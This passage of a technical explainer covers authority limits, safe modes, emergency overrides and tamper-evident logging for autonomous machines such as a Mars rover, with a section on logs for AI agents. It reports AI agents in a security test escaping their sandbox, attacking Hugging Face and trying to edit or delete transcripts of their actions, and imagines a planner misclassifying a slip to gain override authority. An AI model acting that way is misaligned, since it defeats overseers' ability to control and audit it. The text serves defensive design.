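where Xₜ is the current state of the system and its surroundings. When either condition fails, authority shrinks according to rules that people set in advance. It can recover if new evidence arrives, but never beyond the ceiling in the original grant. After the wheel failure, the limit might fall from 150 metres a day to 20.

Commands already waiting in a queue also need to be checked. In Shajari's example, a trading program's order is approved under version 41 of the program's authority and queued. New evidence then reduces the trading limit, which creates version 42. A gate at the point where the order takes effect compares the version numbers and rejects the old order, which then needs a new approval. The rover's gate could do the same for a drive that it approved at 10:00 and that is due to start at 10:06, if a wheel fails at 10:05.

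Shajari tested the method only on simulated trading. The tests covered how authority shrinks and recovers and how the gate rejects outdated orders, but they did not measure whether the method prevents harm. A rover also has fewer and less reliable sources of evidence than a trading desk.

Like information about the mission's phase, this evidence must come from outside the planner. It can also expire when nothing is wrong. If a slope survey counts as valid for ten days, every permission that depends on it lapses partway through an 18-day conjunction, just as a ten-day lease would.

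Restoring authority is riskier than reducing it, because a false report of a repair gives the rover a permission it shouldn't have, while a false report of a broken wheel makes it drive less than it could. The operators could let authority shrink automatically and require a signed message from Earth to restore it. A single false reading could then keep the rover on short drives for the rest of the communications gap, so it makes more sense to let the onboard gate restore low-risk permissions such as photography.

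## What the system may do when nobody answers

Suppose the rover is halfway across a slope and out of contact when its permission to drive ends, because its lease has expired or a wheel has failed. The gate blocks the next drive command, which leaves the rover on the slope with night coming and its battery running down. Its designers therefore also have to decide in advance what it does instead of driving.

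### Refusing, stopping and carrying on

A gate fails closed if it refuses an action whenever it can't complete its check, for example because the position estimate is missing. The term covers only that decision, not what the machine does next. A safe state is the condition the whole system enters when it lacks the authority or information to continue. A fail-operational system keeps performing an essential function after something breaks, though perhaps less well. An emergency override temporarily grants more authority than usual, because staying within normal limits would do greater harm.

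The table applies these terms to the rover and to a capsule returning through the atmosphere.

| Term | Rover | Capsule in re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Refuses to drive without a valid position | Refuses a steering command with an invalid code |
| Safe state | Parked on firm ground, with heaters and radio on | Heat shield forward, on a path to splashdown |
| Fail-operational | Stays warm after one of two heater circuits fails | Keeps steering after one computer fails |
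| Emergency override | Drives 10 metres without a valid position to get off a sliding slope | Lets the crew steer outside the normal limits |

One machine can combine several of these behaviors. The capsule, for example, can refuse every invalid command and still steer itself. To allow this, the gate needs a short list of actions that it never blocks for lack of a current permission. The rover's list would include running the heaters and listening for Earth. If those actions depended on its seven-day lease, the heaters would shut off when the lease expired and the rover would freeze.

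### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing an action is safe only if the machine can safely go without it until communication returns. A rover on level ground usually can. Eurasia Review contrasts it with a returning capsule, which can't pause its descent and must maintain guidance and stabilization while following contingency plans that engineers qualified beforehand. Stopping can be risky even for a rover, such as when its drill is deep in a rock and could jam.

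An aircraft can wait for a while, but its energy limits how long. If a drone loses its link, the longest it can circle in the hope of getting the link back is

waiting time = flying time left − time to reach a landing site − reserve

A drone with 20 minutes of battery, a 12-minute flight home and a 5-minute reserve can wait 3 minutes for a reply before it has to turn back. A ship that stops its engines keeps moving with the wind and current. If it drifts at 2 knots towards a coast 10 nautical miles away, it runs aground in five hours.

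### Robotaxis in a power cut

Stopping can also be safe for one machine but harmful when hundreds do it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits until somebody answers. The assistants give advice but don't drive the cars, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

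Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (2026), some signals were out from noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

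Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation agency, SFCTA (2026), writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco).

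About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, as The Star reports. They serve the whole fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 for each assistant. That works as long as few cars need help at once. If N assistants each take s minutes to deal with a request and requests arrive at a rate of λ per minute, then the backlog after t minutes is

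backlog = (λ − N/s) × t, when λ is greater than N/s

For example, 70 assistants who each take half a minute per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 55 minutes 1,100 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request waits almost eight minutes. This delay builds up even though requests exceed capacity by only 14%, and cars that block a junction can cause more congestion, which leads to more requests.

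A car can be in a contact gap even when its radio link works perfectly, because the answer can come too late to affect its decision. Spacecraft teams know in advance when the Moon will block their signal, but this kind of gap isn't scheduled.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, Cyprus Mail reports. Extra staff would help, but in a disaster every car sends requests at the same time, so the company would have to pay many people who are idle on most days. Waymo has also reduced the need for requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and that one decision replaces many separate approvals because it gives the cars enough context to cross intersections with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert.

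This remedy covers only the emergency the company has already had. Cummings told Axios that a power cut was "not an edge case" in California, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University proposed mock disaster drills with city officials (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after more gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

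### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

A spacecraft in safe mode stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels to the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits and listens for commands. For the rover, safe mode means parking and suspending the planner's authority to drive and drill. This gives people time to find out what went wrong, but if the radio receiver has failed, the rover could wait for ever.

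A command-loss timer deals with that case by counting the time since the last valid command and starting a preset response when it reaches its limit. The rover might first switch to its backup receiver, and a few days later to another antenna. Viking Lander 1 had a timer of this kind, programmed to switch on the lander's transmitter after about two months of silence.

The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or the team has just not sent anything. In April 1978, the controllers of Voyager 2, a NASA probe on its way to the outer planets, went a week without sending it a command. The timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to have a fault. The probe switched back to its main receiver, but that soon failed for good. The team had to wait another week for the timer to select the faulty backup again, and Voyager 2 has depended on that receiver ever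 since.

The limit T therefore has to satisfy

longest planned silence < T < time the system can survive with the fault

For an 18-day solar conjunction, the rover's team might set T to 25 days. If a failed receiver is the only problem, the rover can probably survive that long. But if a wrong setting would drain its battery in ten days, any T longer than the conjunction is too long, and the rover has to detect the low charge itself.

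Only an authenticated command should restart the timer. Otherwise an attacker could keep a faulty receiver in use by sending noise that registers as contact. An attacker can also jam the link until the timer runs out, so the response should change how the rover receives commands, but not whose commands it accepts. Trying another antenna is reasonable, but accepting unauthenticated commands after 25 days would let anyone able to jam the link for that long take over the rover.

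### Voyager 2's scheduled recovery

A machine can also correct itself at fixed times, whether or not it has detected a problem. On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe, almost 20 billion kilometres away, could no longer receive commands or return data to Earth.

Several times a year, Voyager 2 resets its orientation to point its antenna at Earth. NASA said the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. Before then, antennas on Earth picked up the probe's carrier signal, and the station in Canberra sent a high-power command to turn the antenna back towards Earth. Signals took 18.5 hours each way, so the team waited 37 hours to learn whether the command had worked. Data began to arrive again on 4 August.

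The high-power command was improvised and might have failed, whereas the October reset needed nothing from Earth. A scheduled reset limits how long an error can last. If resets come every 90 days, an error that occurs at a random time lasts 45 days on average and 90 at most. More frequent resets correct errors sooner but interrupt other work more often.

The reset also has to use information that the error hasn't damaged, which Viking's timer could not do. The rover should keep its recovery routine and the data it needs in memory that ordinary commands can't change.

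### Rules for drones, ships and weapons

On Earth, other people share the air, roads and water with the machine, so regulators also have an interest in what it does when its communications link fails.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the pilot of a small drone decide what it should do if it loses contact. Under the FAA's Part 107 rules, the pilot must ensure beforehand that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Many drones hover for a set time and then fly home, but the rule doesn't require this, and a drone flying straight home could hit an obstacle such as a crane. Part 107 normally requires the drone to stay within the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate Part 108 for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

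Larger drones share the sky with airliners, so operators program a lost-link procedure as part of the flight plan to make the drones' behavior predictable to others. If an aircraft loses its pilot's link, it can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers, who can then keep other traffic away from its programmed route.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships. Under the code, if one system leaves its design limits but the ship as a whole is still within its operating envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue. If the ship can't stay within the envelope, it enters a predefined "fallback state". The owner has to plan how the ship enters that state, stays in it safely and recovers from it. If the fallback also fails,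 contingency plans apply.

The code calls for fallback states that avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. It allows several such states rather than telling every ship to stop, since anchoring may suit shallow water but be impossible in the deep ocean. The code also treats an untrustworthy link much like a lost one. If intruders break into the control centre ashore, the ship's operators need a separate way to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from another location, including on board. Its owners may reconnect it to the old centre only after checking that the centre is secure.

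The code has been voluntary since it took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the planned date for a mandatory version. The code doesn't apply to warships.

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its communications link, it must not select and attack targets that an authorized person hasn't already chosen. The January 2023 edition requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If it is also out of contact, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

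This rule comes closest to simply refusing to act, because a needless attack cannot be undone. However, it does not settle where a drone should fly once it may no longer fire. If the drone always flies straight home, an opponent who jams its link can predict its route.

### Emergency override

Normal permissions can be dangerous when they block urgent access. For example, a doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who belongs to another department. Many hospitals therefore have "break-glass" access, which lets staff override the normal restrictions. US health privacy rules require a procedure for getting necessary electronic records in an emergency.

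Dean Povey generalised the idea in *Optimistic Security* (1999). Rule designers can't foresee every legitimate need, so he proposed letting people exceed their usual permissions through restricted operations that the system records. Administrators would later review the record, undo improper changes and penalise misuse.

An override of this kind has five parts, which might look like this in a hospital and on the rover.

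| Part | Hospital | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A doctor states why the record is needed | Independent sensors show that the rover is sliding |
| Scope | One patient's record | Up to 10 metres back along its own tracks |
| Automatic end | When the shift is over | After 10 metres or 10 minutes |
| Record | Name, time, reason and pages opened | Sensor readings, software version and each command |
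| Review | A privacy officer checks it the next day | The driving team checks it at the next contact |

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital records system and found that staff used exceptional access too often, and in too many situations, for it to count as an exception. Nobody could practically search the log for misuse because it was so large and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative. If the rover triggers its override every week, its team should change the ordinary limits.

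Two of Povey's safeguards, undoing an action and punishing misuse, are also much weaker on Mars. Administrators can restore an altered file, but nobody can unseal a sample tube or recover a rover that has fallen down a cliff. A doctor who opens a celebrity's file may lose a job, but that threat doesn't deter software, and people review the rover's actions only days later. The override's narrow scope has to make up for both weaknesses, so it should cover only actions whose worst outcome the team would accept in advance, and it shouldn't cover drilling at all.

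### Who decides that there is an emergency?

On a crewed ship, the master can judge whether there is an emergency, but on the rover the planner may be the only component that interprets the whole situation. If the planner's report alone could trigger the override, the planner could get extra authority whenever its plan needed it. For example, a planner that has learned to reach outcrops quickly may classify a small slip as the start of a slide because the override opens a shorter route.

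Like other evidence for a permission, the trigger therefore has to come from outside the planner. The gate could require two of three tilt sensors to agree. If each gives a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least two do so together is

3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, that is about 0.03%. The calculation no longer holds if the sensors share a cause of error, such as one faulty computer that reads all three.

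Many emergencies don't have such a clear signal. Thummala and colleagues give the example of a sudden rise in processor load, which may mean malware, a software defect or a harmless change of settings. On the ground, specialists can compare several systems and discuss the cause for hours, but a spacecraft may have seconds or minutes. If it does nothing, an intruder may stay active for the whole contact gap. If it reacts to a false alarm, it may lose an observation or waste propellant.

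A workable compromise is to require independent evidence when the planner requests more authority, but not when it requests less. It may stop the rover without such evidence, for instance, but can't use the override. The gate should also limit overrides, perhaps to one per contact gap, because ten false alarms at 10 metres each would move the rover 100 metres.

### When false readings trigger fault protection

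A spacecraft's fault protection software responds to faults without waiting for people. It can switch off heaters, restart computers, turn the spacecraft and put it into safe mode. The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA catalogue calls it a "high-privilege, autonomous spacecraft function" because an attacker who can deceive it can trigger any of these actions.

Thummala and colleagues describe how false sensor readings could harm a spacecraft. If an attacker makes a temperature sensor report overheating, fault protection switches off the heaters and the batteries freeze. Similarly, a false voltage reading can make a battery look full, so the software stops charging it in sunlight and it slowly runs down. In both cases, the commands come from the spacecraft's own trusted software, so authentication doesn't catch them. In practice, anyone who can change a reading has the authority to cause whatever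 that reading triggers, even if the permissions table doesn't allow the sensor to do anything.

Safe mode can make an attack easier. According to The Aerospace Corporation, some spacecraft relax their checks in safe mode to simplify recovery. They may reset the counters that block repeated commands, check time stamps less strictly or accept a wider range of commands. An attacker could use a false reading to put the rover into safe mode and, if the counters reset, resend recorded commands.

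The Aerospace Corporation recommends examining every protective response before launch. Designers should ask whether an adversary could trigger it deliberately and whether the resulting state would help that adversary. Thummala and colleagues add that a restart must restore a known good cryptographic state rather than a permissive one. The rover's safe mode should therefore keep the same keys, replay counter and audit log, even if this slows some recoveries.

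Fault protection can also check readings against each other. A full-charge reading from a battery after a long night with the heaters on is probably wrong, and so is a temperature reading that jumps 40 degrees in a second. When the evidence conflicts, fault protection can choose a reversible response, such as switching the heaters off for 20 minutes and then checking a second sensor.

Fault protection can't reject strange readings too readily, however, because real faults also produce them. Thummala and colleagues note that conservative fault protection already limits many kinds of malicious damage, since it responds to unknown faults whatever their cause. Fault protection can also go wrong without an attacker, as it did with the overheated battery on Mars Global Surveyor.

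## How a log can reveal tampering

The rover's emergency override is acceptable only because the driving team reviews the record of it at the next contact. By then, an intruder or a faulty planner may have had days to change that record. AI agents have already tried this. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that outside investigators found attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions.

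A log is tamper-evident if people who check it can detect later changes to its entries. Cryptography can't make a log tamper-proof, meaning impossible to change, because software that controls the memory holding the log can always erase it. Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Encryption keeps an intruder from reading the log but not from deleting it. A backup can restore lost entries, but if two copies differ, the backup doesn't show which one is genuine.

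### A chain of three entries

Suppose the rover's log has three entries:

- **E₁, 09:00:** the planner asks to drive 40 metres, and the gate allows it.
- **E₂, 09:30:** somebody raises the gate's tilt limit from 10 degrees to 40.
- **E₃, 10:15:** the planner asks to drive 15 metres across a slope, and the gate allows it.

An intruder wants to hide E₂.

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short digest, here 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. In a hash chain, the rover computes each digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

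Y₁ = H(E₁)

Y₂ = H(Y₁, E₂)

Y₃ = H(Y₂, E₃)

The last digest, Y₃, is the head of the chain and depends on all three entries. If the intruder only changes "40" to "10" in E₂, Y₂ no longer matches that entry. But the hash function is public and the chain contains no secret, so the intruder can recompute Y₂ and Y₃ to make the log consistent again.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents and tests two kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 events. With only a hash chain, the checker caught simple edits at nine of ten positions. It missed the edit to the last event because no later entry exists to expose the change. The hash chain also never revealed the tampering when the checker was given a second, internally consistent version of the history.

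### Signing the entries

The rover can add a secret key K and store an authentication code with each digest:

Zⱼ = MAC(K, Yⱼ)

Someone who can alter only a stored copy of the log, for example on a relay orbiter, can't produce valid codes for a changed version. But the rover has to keep K on board to write each entry, so an intruder who takes over the logging software can use K to produce valid codes for a rewritten log.

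A public-key signature has the same weakness, because the signing key is also on board. But as with commands, whoever checks the log can't forge it. Kodathala (2026), describing *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that checks AI agents' actions, acknowledges that codes made with a shared key don't convince anyone who distrusts the operator. This limitation matters far more to a shipowner in a dispute with an insurer than to a rover team reading its own log.

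### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to replace the key after each entry. The rover and the ground share a first key, A₁. In slightly simplified form, the rover then computes

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and erases Aⱼ. Anyone can go from A₃ to A₄, but nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover A₃.

If the intruder breaks in at 11:00, the only key on board is A₄. To hide the change in E₂, the intruder would need A₂ and A₃ to compute new codes for Y₂ and Y₃. The ground still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every code. It has to guard A₁, because anyone who steals it can forge the whole log.

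The same keys can keep the log's contents secret. Schneier and Kelsey use Aⱼ to derive a separate encryption key for each entry, so an intruder can't read entries from before the break-in. This suits military drones and undersea vehicles, which strangers may capture or find.

The method depends on erasing old keys completely. Flash memory often leaves old data in place when it stores a new version, so the rover should keep the current key in memory that it can overwrite in place. Radiation can flip a bit in that key, which makes every later code look forged. Ground controllers can test for this by trying each of the 256 possible single-bit errors in each key near the point where the codes stop matching.

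An intruder who arrives after the rover writes E₃ but before it replaces A₃ can still change E₃. The method also doesn't protect entries that the rover writes after the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, so the first suspicious entry doesn't reliably show when the break-in happened.

### Cutting off the end

The intruder can also delete E₂ and E₃, and the remaining entry will still have a valid digest and code. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a system that screens AI-generated genome-editing plans, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A checker who has only the log therefore can't tell whether entries have been deleted from the end.

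The ground therefore needs an anchor, which is a short log digest held by a party that the log's writer does not control. It also needs the number of entries that the digest covers. If the ground holds Y₃ and the number 3, a log with one entry fails the check immediately. When the log later grows to 500 entries, the ground can use the number to find the digest at position 3 and compare it with Y₃.

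Entries written since the last anchor are harder to protect. Evolving keys help because an intruder who deletes E₂ and E₃ can't replace them with valid entries without A₂, so the valid log ends at 09:00. But operators on the ground can detect the deletion only if they know the log should have continued. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, note that knowing this would require entries at a fixed rate, which they consider wasteful because most logs record irregular events.

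An hourly "still running" entry of 512 bytes would add only about 12 kilobytes a day to a rover's log. A gap of more than an hour before contact would then show that entries were missing or that the logger had failed, though not what the missing entries contained. An undersea vehicle that returns after each dive can instead write a closing entry and erase its last key. An intruder who breaks in afterwards can't create a valid closing entry at an earlier point in the log.

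Ma and Tsudik also show that checking only the newest code can miss tampering. Suppose the ground last received the log after E₁, and the intruder breaks in after E₃. The intruder edits E₂, recomputes Y₂ and Y₃, leaves Z₂ and Z₃ unchanged, and uses A₄ to write a valid E₄. The ground will miss the edit if it checks only the chain and Z₄, so it must also check Z₂ and Z₃. A digest and a code together take 64 bytes per entry.

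To save that space, Ma and Tsudik combine all the codes into one. For example, the rover could keep a running total

Sⱼ = H(Sⱼ₋₁, Zⱼ)

and erase each Zⱼ afterwards. The intruder finds only S₃ and can't work back to S₁. This also prevents truncation, unless the intruder recorded an earlier total when the rover transmitted it. The drawback is that the ground needs every entry to check any one of them, which takes a long time over a slow link.

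### Proving one entry without the rest

A Merkle tree arranges digests in a binary tree instead of a chain. For the three entries, the rover computes

hⱼ = H(0, Eⱼ) for each entry

h₁₂ = H(1, h₁, h₂)

root = H(1, h₁₂, h₃)

The 0 marks an entry and the 1 marks a pair of digests, so nobody can pass off one as the other. If the ground already holds the root as an anchor, it can check E₂ without E₁ or E₃. The rover sends E₂, h₁ and h₃, and the ground computes h₂, then h₁₂, then the root, and compares the result with its anchor.

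Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n digests. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach report that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to public logs of website certificates, where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) specifies a tree in which each node above the entries is a hash of its children. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft for logs of users' encryption keys, distinguishes inclusion proofs, which show that a log contains an entry, as in the example with E₂, from consistency proofs, which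 show that a newer version of a log only adds to an older version.

Suppose the ground holds Monday's root for three entries and receives Tuesday's for seven. The rover sends four digests, totalling only 128 bytes: h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and the combined digest of entries 5 to 7. The ground can compute Monday's root from h₁₂ and h₃, and Tuesday's from all four. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged, because an intruder who had changed any of them couldn't produce such a proof. The intruder could still have replaced later entries.

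These proofs don't replace evolving keys. A root computed after a break-in covers whatever the intruder has put in the log, so a valid inclusion proof shows only that an entry belongs to that version of the log.

### What fits through a contact window

If the small satellite with the 9.6-kilobit-per-second link can send as much as it receives, 0.72 megabytes a day, then a 50-megabyte log takes

50 / 0.72 ≈ 69 days

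and leaves no room for anything else. At 512 bytes per entry, the link carries about 1,400 entries a day. If the satellite writes more than that, its operators never catch up.

A 32-byte digest takes less than three hundredths of a second to send, and under three seconds even over an underwater sound link that carries only 100 bits per second. The digest commits the satellite to one version of the log without showing what happened, and the operators can request individual entries later.

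In a log of a million entries, the proof for one entry needs about 20 digests, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, the satellite has to send 640 bytes. With a plain chain, it would have to send the digests of all later entries, on average half a million of them, or 16 megabytes. That is 25,000 times as much data. Kelsey and Schneier (1999), in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, redesigned their log for slow links by reducing the data exchanged during checking.

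Someone still has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines isn't tamper-evident, and that a dishonest logger can safely alter any entry it knows nobody will check. The operators should therefore choose entries at random and announce their choice only after they have the root. If a share f of the entries no longer matches that root, then k random requests find at least one of them with probability

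1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the entries are bad, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The entries and their proofs take about 0.35 megabytes, roughly half a day's capacity. But if E₂ is the only bad entry in a million, 300 random requests have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Changes to limits, keys and software are rare and important, so the satellite can keep them in a separate small log and send that log in full.

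### The exposed window

An anchor protects only the entries it covers, so the log is exposed from the last anchor until the next. Suppose the rover sends an anchor at time a, an intruder breaks in at time b, and the next contact comes at time c. With a fixed key, the intruder can rewrite everything since the anchor. With evolving keys, the intruder can forge only what the rover logs after the break-in:

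period open to forgery = c − a with a fixed key, and c − b with evolving keys

For example, suppose the rover sends an anchor at noon on Monday, an attacker breaks in at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, and the next contact is at noon on Wednesday.

| Method | The 30 hours before the break-in | The 18 hours after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | Intruder can rewrite or delete entries | Intruder can write anything |
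| Evolving keys | Intruder can delete entries, but not replace them | Intruder can write anything |

In an 18-day solar conjunction with a break-in on day 15, evolving keys reduce the period open to forgery from 18 days to 3. They don't help if the break-in comes on the first day.

On a network, operators can shorten the window by anchoring more often. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that an agent performing one action a second has a window of about 17 minutes if it anchors after every 1,000 actions, and 10 seconds if it anchors after every 10. During a contact gap, the rover's digests stay on board, where an intruder can replace them. The window therefore starts at the last anchor that reached another location, even if the rover computes a new digest every minute.

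A rover can send the latest digest of its log to an orbiter instead of to Earth. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange the latest digests from their hash chains and record them in each other's logs. A solar conjunction doesn't interrupt the link between a rover and an orbiter overhead. If the orbiter stores the rover's digest once a day, the window for undetected tampering shrinks from 18 days to about one, as long as the intruder doesn't control the orbiter too.

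An anchor also helps date log entries, because the entries it covers existed no later than the anchor. Brömme cautions that an anchor doesn't give the exact time of an event. For a rover on Mars, ground controllers can subtract the signal's travel time from the digest's arrival time. If a digest arrives at 10:44 after 22 minutes in transit, the entries it covers existed by 10:22, whatever the rover's clock showed.

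### Three recent systems for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ both use hash chains. Agent Flight Recorder adds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and publishes a digest of each tree. aiAuthZ records each decision its gateway makes and can export the head of the chain for someone else to keep. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents its system as a source of evidence for audits. The system packs the record of a whole agent run into a file and adds a signature, a time stamp from an outside authority and an entry in a Merkle log.

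| System | Measured cost | What its users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | That the published digests remain available and unchanged |
| NovaFabric | 76 kilobytes per run; running time changed by −1.8% (median) or +3.2% (mean) | The recording software, the holder of the signing key, the time-stamp authority, and the log's operator and witnesses |
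| aiAuthZ | 6 to 30 microseconds per decision | The gateway's computer and master key, and whoever keeps the head of the chain |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable. The 48 microseconds for Agent Flight Recorder is the total time to record an event. Plain logging took 20, so the recorder's protections and more detailed format added about 28. The aiAuthZ figure covers the permission check as well as the logging. For NovaFabric, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −10.5% to +16.9%, so the test couldn't separate the effect of recording from ordinary variation in the agent's speed.

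All three systems ran on ordinary computers. On a rover processor a hundred times slower, 48 microseconds would become about 5 milliseconds, which is still negligible compared with the time a drive or drilling operation takes. Storage and transmission are tighter limits. NovaFabric records are 76 kilobytes each, so the small satellite could send about nine a day.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested three kinds of tampering with a sealed record: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. NovaFabric's checker rejected all three. However, anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. NovaFabric also has independent witnesses sign the state of the Merkle log so that a dishonest operator can't show two auditors different histories. None of the three systems can show that an agent recorded everything it did.

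### Does a blockchain add anything?

Agent Flight Recorder keeps the log private but publishes its digests on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one digest for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, publishing one digest a day from a rover would cost about $7 a day on the first network and less than a cent on the second.

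Cost is therefore not a strong objection, but a second organization could store the same 32 bytes at least as cheaply. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that every option except a blockchain requires the parties to a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor.

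Their tests didn't include any of these alternatives, so they don't show that the system has any advantage over them. The system detected every alternative history once it had published digests to compare with, but a digest held by any honest outsider would have exposed the same forgeries. Brömme, who also proposes blockchain anchoring, writes that time-stamping services and transparency logs can provide similar properties under different trust assumptions.

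For a Mars rover, a blockchain adds little. The space agency and its partners know each other years before launch and can choose a second organization then to receive the log's digests. During a contact gap, the rover can reach neither that organization nor a blockchain. After the gap, the rover's own team would normally post the digest and could delay or withhold it. A second organization with its own antenna could receive the digest directly from the rover.

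A blockchain is easier to justify when uncrewed ships collide and their owners are two companies that have never dealt with each other. Even then, the digest shows only that a ship's log hasn't changed since its owner published that digest. If the log is lost with the ship, nobody can reconstruct it from the 32-byte digest.

### Deleting private data

Logs can contain personal data that the operators have to delete. A driverless mine truck, for example, might record images of workers. But a hash chain seems to require keeping every entry forever, since removing one breaks the link to the next.

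The usual solution is to keep the sensitive content outside the chain. The truck encrypts each image, stores it separately and puts only a digest in the log entry. Operators can then delete an image by destroying it or its encryption key, while the log entry stays in the chain. Kodathala's system similarly clears the encrypted content, keeps the record of each decision and logs the deletion as a new entry, so auditors can still verify the chain.

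If an entry contains the digest of a short text, such as a worker's name, anyone can hash a list of names and look for a match. The truck can prevent this by hashing an encrypted version of the text, or by adding a random number to the text before hashing it and deleting that number along with the text.

Agent Flight Recorder derives the key for each event from a group key, which is derived from a master key. Deleting only the event's key is not enough, because someone could compute it again. The operators also have to destroy the key material it was derived from, after giving the other events in the group new protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law, since compliance may also depend on what the remaining data reveals.

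A logger with permission to delete events can use it to hide evidence. Crosby and Wallach address this by labelling the parts of the tree with properties of the events below them, such as an expiry date. The logger can then delete old events and prove that it removed only those the agreed rule allowed.

A deletion command to a remote machine may also arrive late. If the mine's operators want images gone after 30 days, the truck should destroy the keys on that schedule by itself, except the keys to images that an investigation needs. The operators have to make that exception before the truck destroys the keys, because they can't recover the images afterwards.

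## Whether a log is complete and true

Valid codes and anchors show that nobody has changed the rover's log since the rover sent its last anchor, but the log may have been wrong from the start. The driving team needs to know four things about an entry such as "10:15: drove 15 metres across the slope, no wheel slip".

| Property | What it means here | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the entry since the rover wrote it | Hash chains, evolving keys and anchors |
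| Complete | The log also lists every other drive that day | A separate record that every drive must leave |
| Accurate | The rover really drove 15 metres without slipping | Measurements that don't depend on the log's writer |
| Explanatory | The log shows why the planner chose the slope | Saved inputs and tests of the planner, though only in part |

A log entry can be valid without being complete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification provider that took digests of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would accept. A digest of such a reading is valid but covers only the beginning of the page.

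### False records with valid seals

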